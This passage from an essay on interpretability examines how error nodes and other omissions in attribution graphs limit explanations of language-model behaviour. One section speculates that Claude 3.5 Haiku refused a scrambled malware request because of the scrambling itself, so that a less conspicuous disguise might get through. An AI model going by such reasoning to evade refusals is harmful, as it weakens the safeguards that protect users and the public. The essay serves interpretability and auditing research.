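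In the Aunt Sally example, one set of attention heads attends from first names to the titles before them and marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the important heads' input at "Sally", the model began to predict generic names for aunts, but they had to do this for roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough, probably because other heads otherwise compensate.

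For the history question, the important heads attend to features that mark a correct answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. But they couldn't fully explain how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens. The method recorded an omission that would previously have gone unmarked, which is an improvement even though the question stayed open.

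One of their examples is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. When they changed "yellow" to "red", features on "banana" still fed the answer, and the differences between the features in the two versions didn't explain why the answer changed. Different attention heads carried the information in each version. One set responds when the colour and the fruit match, and another responds when they don't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to those heads turned "Yes" into "No". An ordinary attribution graph doesn't show this distinction because it adds all the heads together.

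This added detail is hard to obtain with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, but this makes steps through MLP blocks nonlinear, and the edges may apply only to the prompt being studied. The method also explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern, in which a higher score for one position reduces the attention given to others. A head may attend to one position mainly because the scores for the others are low, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand.

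A more thorough solution is to replace attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a sparse substitute for an attention layer, and combines it with transcoders in a two-layer model. The resulting graph recovered the induction circuit, though the model was too small to show much else. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this type, built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, for Qwen3-1.7B. A substitute for attention also has reconstruction errors, which a graph can include as error nodes. But when Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention, errors built up across layers and their graphs consisted mostly of error nodes.

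### Frozen normalization

Normalization roughly divides the residual stream by its length, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old length even if the stream changes. Suppose the stream consists of two parts at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. A feature that reads only the first part receives 3/5, or 0.6. If someone removes the second part, the total length falls to 3 and the feature receives 1 in the original model. The graph has no edge from the second part to the feature, so it predicts no change.

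Models may rely on this effect. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that a layer can suppress old information without deleting it, by writing new information at a larger scale. The old signal then shrinks when the next block normalizes the residual stream. A graph with frozen normalization factors can't show that one feature suppressed another in this way.

This is one of the easier gaps to fill. Researchers could calculate how much each feature adds to the length of the residual stream and report that as a separate kind of edge. They could expose the distortion by comparing an intervention in the original model with the same intervention when the normalization factors are held fixed.

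### Inactive features

Attribution graphs include only active features, but sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature is off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress the features for declining to answer. When the model invents a fact about someone, the important question is why those declining features were inactive.

In an invented example, a feature for declining to answer receives +3 by default and −5 from a feature for a famous name. The total is −2, so its activation is zero and it doesn't appear in the graph. The −5 is also missing, though it may have determined the model's output. If the transcoder correctly predicts that the feature stays off, this omission produces no error.

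Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph as a target and trace its inputs, but they have to know which of tens of millions to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the features involved in declining to answer by comparing paired prompts about Michael Jordan and the made-up "Michael Batkin", focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also propose removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on. This would produce a list of candidates, but it would miss inactive features that several active ones suppress together.

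### Pruned nodes and human labels

Pruning is the best documented of these omissions, since completeness scores count removed nodes as errors and anyone can restore them from the full graph. Labels are harder to check because an edge's weight can be exact even when the labels on both nodes it connects are wrong.

Arithmetic offers a rare chance to find such mistakes, because researchers can check a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found many errors in labels they had based on ordinary text. They had thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

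The wrong label hides a necessary step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers directly adds a contribution from each, so its values satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too, and the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and it uses intermediate features for particular pairs of digits. A reader with the wrong label would think the model had already computed the sum at that point.

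Testing the graph on 36 + 59 wouldn't expose the mistake, because both labels fit that prompt. A sum such as 32 + 53 would, since it ends in 5 without involving a 6 or a 9. Unlike with addition, nobody can list all the relevant inputs for most features, such as those for different kinds of refusal.

Researchers could still attach an accuracy score to each label. *Sparse Transformer* includes a test in which a language model describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict which new texts activate it. In a model designed to have readable neurons, the predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers could use such scores to spot vague labels, although a description can score well and still miss the distinction that matters for a particular prompt.

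Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that seemed to mean "say 'during'" was active in only some of the contexts. The features became more specific as the CLT grew, so a researcher who trains a larger dictionary to shrink the error nodes may get features that are even narrower than their labels.

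## When error nodes undermine an explanation

No fixed cutoff, such as rejecting any graph in which errors have more than 30% of the influence, reliably separates attribution graphs worth believing from the rest. An error share that is harmless on one prompt can undermine the explanation of another. Even on a single prompt, it can undermine some claims and not others.

### Two answers with the same error share

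A model's choice between two tokens depends on the margin, which is the chosen token's logit minus its rival's. Edges into logits are linear, so a node's contribution to the margin is its edge to the chosen token minus its edge to the rival. Suppose that the contributions on two invented prompts are as follows:

| | Features for the answer | Features against it | Errors | Margin | Margin without errors |
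|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | +4.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Close answer | +2.0 | −2.5 | +1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

In both cases the errors supply 1.5 of the 6.0 logits of unsigned contribution, or 25%. If only the two tokens compete, removing the errors lowers the probability of the clear answer from 99.8% to 98.9% and that of the close answer from 73% to 38%, which makes the rival token more likely than the close answer. Someone who explained the close answer by the features that contribute +2.0 would be wrong, because other features outweigh them and the answer leads only when the errors are included.

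The two answers also differ in how well they survive a change in the errors. Let $F$ be the features' total contribution to the margin and $E$ the errors'. After an intervention these become $F'$ and $E'$, but the graph predicts a margin of $F' + E$ because it holds the errors constant. If the graph is right about $F'$, it picks the right winner whenever

$$|F' + E| > |E' - E|$$

Suppose a researcher suppresses features worth 0.5 in each case. The graph then predicts a margin of 5.5 for the clear answer and 0.5 for the close one. The errors' contribution would have to fall by more than 5.5 to reverse the clear answer, but a fall of just over 0.5, a third of their original contribution, would reverse the close one.

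Published scores measure influence on logits, which can be quite different from influence on the margin between two logits. An error node that adds 3 to the logits of both "basketball" and "football" doesn't change the margin between them. One that adds 1 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football" has less influence on each logit but shifts the margin by 2.

Errors can also act through features. The local replacement model is linear as long as the same features stay active, so a researcher can replace each feature's activation with the sum of its incoming edges and repeat until only embeddings, errors and fixed bias terms remain. If a feature contributes +2 to the margin and gets half its input from an error node, +1 comes from the error. This gives a signed total for the errors without normalizing shares. In the clear case, if a third of the features' 4.5 came from errors, the errors'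 total would be 3.0 and the answer would be the same without them.

The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that removing the errors could push some features below their thresholds and others above. The final check is to remove the errors and run the model.

### What different claims tolerate

People use attribution graphs to support claims of very different strength. The table lists five of these claims and what a researcher would need to measure for each.

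| Claim | Relevant quantity | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A certain pathway exists | Knock-on effects of suppressing its first step in the original model | Later steps don't change |
| The named features suffice for the answer | Signed margin from those features alone | The margin is negative, or smaller than the errors could plausibly offset |
| A given part of the prompt triggered a feature | Error share of the influence on that feature | Errors supply more than the gap between the competing parts of the prompt |
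| The model used this route and no other | Replacement score, and suppression of the route in the original model | The answer survives suppression, or errors leave room for a second route |
| The output would change by a certain amount | Measured changes under similar interventions | The errors change along with the features |

A claim that a pathway exists can be true even when the error nodes are large. If a basketball feature gets 30% of its input from Michael Jordan features and 70% from error nodes, the Michael Jordan features still contribute, though something else does too. Ameisen and colleagues mostly make claims of this kind. They describe their hypotheses as "snippets" of a graph, in which one feature activates another and the second makes some token more likely. In the sum 36 + 59, for example, they suppressed the features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in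 9, and the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers. This is good evidence that the features help determine the last digit, whatever the error nodes add.

A suppression experiment with no effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a positive result also has limits, and they distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. For example, silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. Sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream, so an experimenter who had only silenced the region would have overestimated its part in singing. Similarly, suppressing a feature can show that the output depends on it without showing what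 the feature computes.

The signed margin determines whether an explanation's features are sufficient for the answer. The calculation should include only the features that the explanation names, since a diagram may leave out features as well as errors. If the features in a diagram contribute +3.0 of the clear answer's +4.5, they would be enough to produce the answer on their own. In the close case, the features together favour the rival, so no selection that fairly represents them could be sufficient.

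The claim that the model used one route and no other is much harder to establish. With the best transcoder on Qwen3-8B, error nodes carry 38% of the influence on average, and that share could easily include a second route. The claim could fail even without errors, since a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every layer exactly and still skip a step that the model performs. Attribution graphs also omit routes through attention patterns. In the graph for the prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

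Suppressing the known route, the obvious test for a second one, can miss a backup. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area, present in both hemispheres, where mice prepare movements. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

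The same design would work for error nodes. Researchers would suppress the named features and replace the errors with their average over many prompts, first separately and then together. If the model still gives the same answer after either change alone but not after both, the errors probably contain a backup route. Making both changes could also push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so the experiment would need a control with equally large random changes.

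Few explanations need to exclude every other route. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model could work without it, and they often see several mechanisms working in parallel. A problem arises when a reader takes "the model does this" to mean "the model does only this". An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden motive needs the stronger claim, and a graph with a large error share can't support it.

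The scores give the least support to claims about how much an intervention would change the output. Two networks can have identical graphs and respond differently to the same intervention, so the error share doesn't determine the size of the response. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* were not designed to measure that size either. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc", and when they inserted an inactive feature, they often set it well above its usual activation. Reporting the range of layers with the largest effect also exaggerates the typical effect. A fair test would fix the strength and layers in advance and compare the predicted change with the measured one.

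### A refusal with no visible trigger

The claim that part of a prompt triggered a feature can fail even when the graph looks fine near the output. The clearest case is Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of the scrambled malware request, where error nodes hid what activated the refusal features at the start of the model's reply.

A graph can score well at the output and still leave earlier steps unexplained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal features supply 90% of the input to the first word of the refusal and error nodes supply the other 10%, but error nodes also supply 85% of the input to the refusal features. The graph then supports the claim that refusal features produced the refusal, but it explains little about why those features were active.

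At least three explanations fit such a graph. The model may have unscrambled the request and classified it as harmful. It may have treated the scrambling itself as a sign of an attempt to get around its training. Or a few words that were still legible may have been enough to trigger the refusal. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the refusal, because if the scrambling alone triggered it, a harmful request in a less conspicuous disguise might succeed.

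The influence matrix $B$ offers a way to measure how far an account of a trigger can go. For a feature $f$ and a part $P$ of the prompt, the traced influence of $P$ is the sum over its embedding nodes, and the untraced influence is the sum over all error nodes:

$$T_P = \sum_{e \in P} B_{f,e}, \qquad U = \sum_{\text{errors } r} B_{f,r}$$

Suppose that one part of the prompt has a traced influence of 0.45, the rest has 0.15, and errors have the remaining 0.40. The first part has three times the traced influence of the rest, but if the errors all depended on the rest, the rest would have 0.55 and the order would reverse. A reversal can be ruled out only if the gap between the two parts is larger than $U$. Here the gap is 0.30 and $U$ is 0.40, so the order could reverse. For the refusal features, $U$ was presumably close to 1, so no comparison between parts of the prompt could have passed this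 test.

This rule assumes the worst case, and the positions of the error nodes can sometimes support a stronger conclusion. If most of the untraced influence comes from errors above the scrambled words, then whatever the model computed there mattered, which narrows down where it processed the trigger. This doesn't help us choose between the three explanations, since all of them involve those words.

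Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the prompt. If the refusal features also fire on a harmless request scrambled in the same way, the scrambling is enough to trigger them. If they don't fire, the content probably matters, and removing the legible words one at a time would show whether the model depends on them. Researchers could also copy the error vectors from the harmless scrambled request into the run on the harmful one, as the AI Safety Camp team did with singular and plural subjects. If the refusal features then weaken, the original errors contained information about harm. None of these tests requires interpreting an error node, but the copying works well only if the two prompts line up token by token.

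### Error nodes and faulty reasoning

If error nodes dominate when a prompt is unusual, they might also indicate that a model's reasoning has gone wrong. A classifier could use their influence as a numerical input without anyone knowing what the errors contain. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues come close to testing this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026, first released in October 2025).

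One study examined Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, as it worked through Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems from GSM8K in written steps. For each step, the researchers built an attribution graph with per-layer transcoders, pruned it, and summarized its structure in a list of numbers. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

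The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% |

Graph structure thus contains information about mistakes. However, the classifier would be hard to use as an alarm because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. At the setting that catches 95% of the mistakes, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 mistakes and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

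Three of the classifier's inputs describe the error nodes left after pruning: their number, their total influence and their average influence. Zhao and colleagues removed inputs in whole groups and give no separate result for any of these three. Removing the group that contains the two influence measures had the largest effect, lowering the arithmetic score from 92.5% to 88.3% and raising false alarms from 37% to 49%. But that group also contains feature activations and a count of active features in each layer, either of which could account for the drop. Removing the group that contains the number of error nodes lowered the score to 89.6%.

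So we can't tell from these results whether error nodes help to flag faulty reasoning. The results on transfer between tasks weakly suggest that they don't do so across all tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 46% on Boolean expressions, slightly worse than guessing. If a large error influence marked bad reasoning everywhere, one might expect better transfer, although a classifier with many inputs may have relied on others. Training one classifier on the three error figures alone, and another on everything else, would settle the question with little extra work.

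Zhao and colleagues also draw conclusions about mechanism, and the error share matters more for those. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After getting 14 for the inner sum, it multiplied by 7 too early. The graph showed a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected a minus-sign mistake by strengthening a multiplication feature.

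These experiments show that the features can change what the model writes, but they are weaker evidence that the early multiplication started with that feature. A last-layer feature acts on the output almost directly, so suppressing one that promotes multiplication should make multiplication less likely whatever caused the mistake. The feature's own inputs would show where the mistake began, and some of them may come from error nodes. Zhao and colleagues report no replacement or completeness scores, so a reader can't judge how much of this earlier computation the graphs contain. They also say that, after inserting the transcoders, they performed all analysis on the modified model. If that includes these interventions, someone would still have to repeat them in the original model. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the fidelity of the transcoders and the attribution method.

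The classifier predicts mistakes on steps it has not seen, and would do so equally well if every graph misdescribed the model in a consistent way. But the graphs are "execution traces" of the model's reasoning only if they describe that reasoning accurately.

### Hypotheses to test, or a defeated purpose

Researchers disagree about how much an uninterpretable remainder should count against circuit analysis. The AI Safety Camp team argues that black-box nodes undermine the entire purpose of looking for circuits, which is to replace opaque computation with parts people can understand. They add that error nodes have a considerable share of the influence on complex, rare or unusual prompts, which are often the ones people most want explained.

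Ameisen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a graph is a source of hypotheses, such as that one feature activates another, to be tested by experiments in the original model. They point out that they found interesting mechanisms in their examples despite the error nodes, and they call these circuits only a partial description of the computation.

I think both positions are right about different claims.

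A pathway that passes its test is a real finding, however large the errors around it. But testing can only confirm or reject hypotheses drawn from the graph, and a mechanism inside an error node never becomes one. A series of successful experiments can therefore give a picture of the model that is accurate about every pathway tested but leaves out the most important mechanism.

Philosophers had a version of this dispute before attribution graphs existed. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods that explain a complex model by building a simpler one. One such method, LIME, approximates a classifier's behaviour around a single case with a linear equation to identify which inputs mattered most. Critics object that the explanations are mere rationalizations, because the simpler model computes something quite different from the original and sometimes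 makes different predictions.

Fleisher answers that idealized scientific models also misrepresent their targets, yet scientists gain genuine understanding from them, so neither perfect fidelity nor a similar algorithm is necessary. This is a good defence against rejecting a graph just because it contains error nodes, but it covers the purpose of LIME better than that of attribution graphs. LIME identifies which inputs mattered, and a linear equation can get that right without resembling the classifier's internals. An attribution graph is also meant to show the steps between input and output, so it is wrong about them if the original model performs different steps.

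In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask for more than behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model. They also ask for explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation matches the model's internal mechanisms as well. They measure this by how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the model's at each layer, over some range of inputs.

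The test must cover a range of inputs because error nodes guarantee a perfect match on the traced prompt. Even then, a cross-layer transcoder that skips a step in the original model's computation can pass. Matching intermediate values is therefore a useful requirement, but it doesn't ensure that the mechanisms match.

### Distortions that matter to the claim

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) uses a rule from the philosopher Michael Strevens to tell good idealizations from bad ones. The rule is that an idealization may distort only factors that make no difference to what it explains. She agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection, and she criticizes evaluations that treat limited fidelity as a fault without asking whether the distortion does harm. But she finds that leading methods for explaining AI often fail as idealizations.

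The ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure. Physicists can check this by putting the forces between molecules back, one term at a time:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

Here $B$ and $C$ depend on the temperature and the gas. When the gas is thin, $n/V$ is small and the added terms almost vanish.

Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the national health institute's model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The 5-kilometre limit put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. People wanted to learn from the model who was to blame, so the limit distorted something that made a difference.

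Attribution graphs contain a similar shortcut, because they trace nothing back past an error node. Suppose two words each contribute 2 to a feature's pre-activation of 4, the first through other features and the second through an error node. The graph attributes 2 to the first word and nothing to the second. Attribution graphs therefore overstate the influence of words that the dictionary handles well, relative to words that it handles badly.

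Unlike the nitrogen model, the graph shows what was cut off, since the other 2 appears as an error. A careful reader of the graph won't conclude that the first word produced the whole result, but a reader of a simplified diagram might, because such diagrams usually show only features. Sullivan includes how an idealization reaches its users among the things to evaluate, along with its purpose and the rules for judging it. By that standard, a graph that is acceptable with its error nodes visible can be misleading when they are hidden.

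Under her rule, a single cutoff fails because whether an error makes a difference depends on what someone wants to explain. In the clear answer above, the errors don't change which token ranks first, but they slightly change its probability. In the scrambled request, the errors may make little difference to how the refusal features produced a refusal, but may account for nearly all of why those features were active.

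### Explanations that could fit anything

Error nodes raise another worry, which is that they make an explanation too easy to fit. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria for choosing between explanations of a neural network. They need such criteria because researchers have published mutually inconsistent accounts of how a network performs the same algorithmic task, each of which seemed valid. One criterion, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation $X$ by

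$$\text{hv}(X) = \log \text{Acc}(X) - k(X)$$

where $\text{Acc}(X)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(X)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score.

With error nodes included, accuracy on the traced prompt is perfect for any set of features, so explanations can differ only in complexity. If the error vectors don't count toward complexity, deleting any feature improves the score, because the error makes up for whatever the feature did. If they do count, they add far more complexity than the features do. In Zhao and colleagues' graphs, one error vector has 4,096 entries, while the transcoder it corrects has at most 128 active features. The criterion therefore gives a sensible result only when applied to the features without the errors.

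Fruitfulness, another of their criteria, avoids the problem because it measures how well an explanation predicts data that were unavailable when someone proposed it. An error vector from one prompt can't be used to predict what happens on another, so any predictive success has to come from the features. A fair test would be to predict that suppressing the Michael Jordan features will also weaken "basketball" on twenty differently worded prompts.

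The most demanding approach that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss is the compact proof. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance, and a better explanation yields a higher minimum with less computation. They must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose they could prove that the errors in the two invented answers always contribute between −1.5 and +1.5. The clear answer would then have a guaranteed margin of at least 3.0. The close answer's minimum would be −2.0, so the proof would not guarantee a positive margin.

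A proof like that would put a true bound on the error in an error node, as Taylor's theorem does for the pendulum. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models. A worst-case bound on an error vector may be so loose that hardly any answer would pass.

Hu and colleagues suggest responding to a large error by reconsidering the unit of explanation instead. They advise researchers to treat the choice of features, neurons or circuits as a hypothesis. They cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces, or groups of directions. If the same is true of transcoders, a claim about one feature over "Jordan" might not hold for another transcoder, while a broader claim about the subspace that contains information about the man still would.
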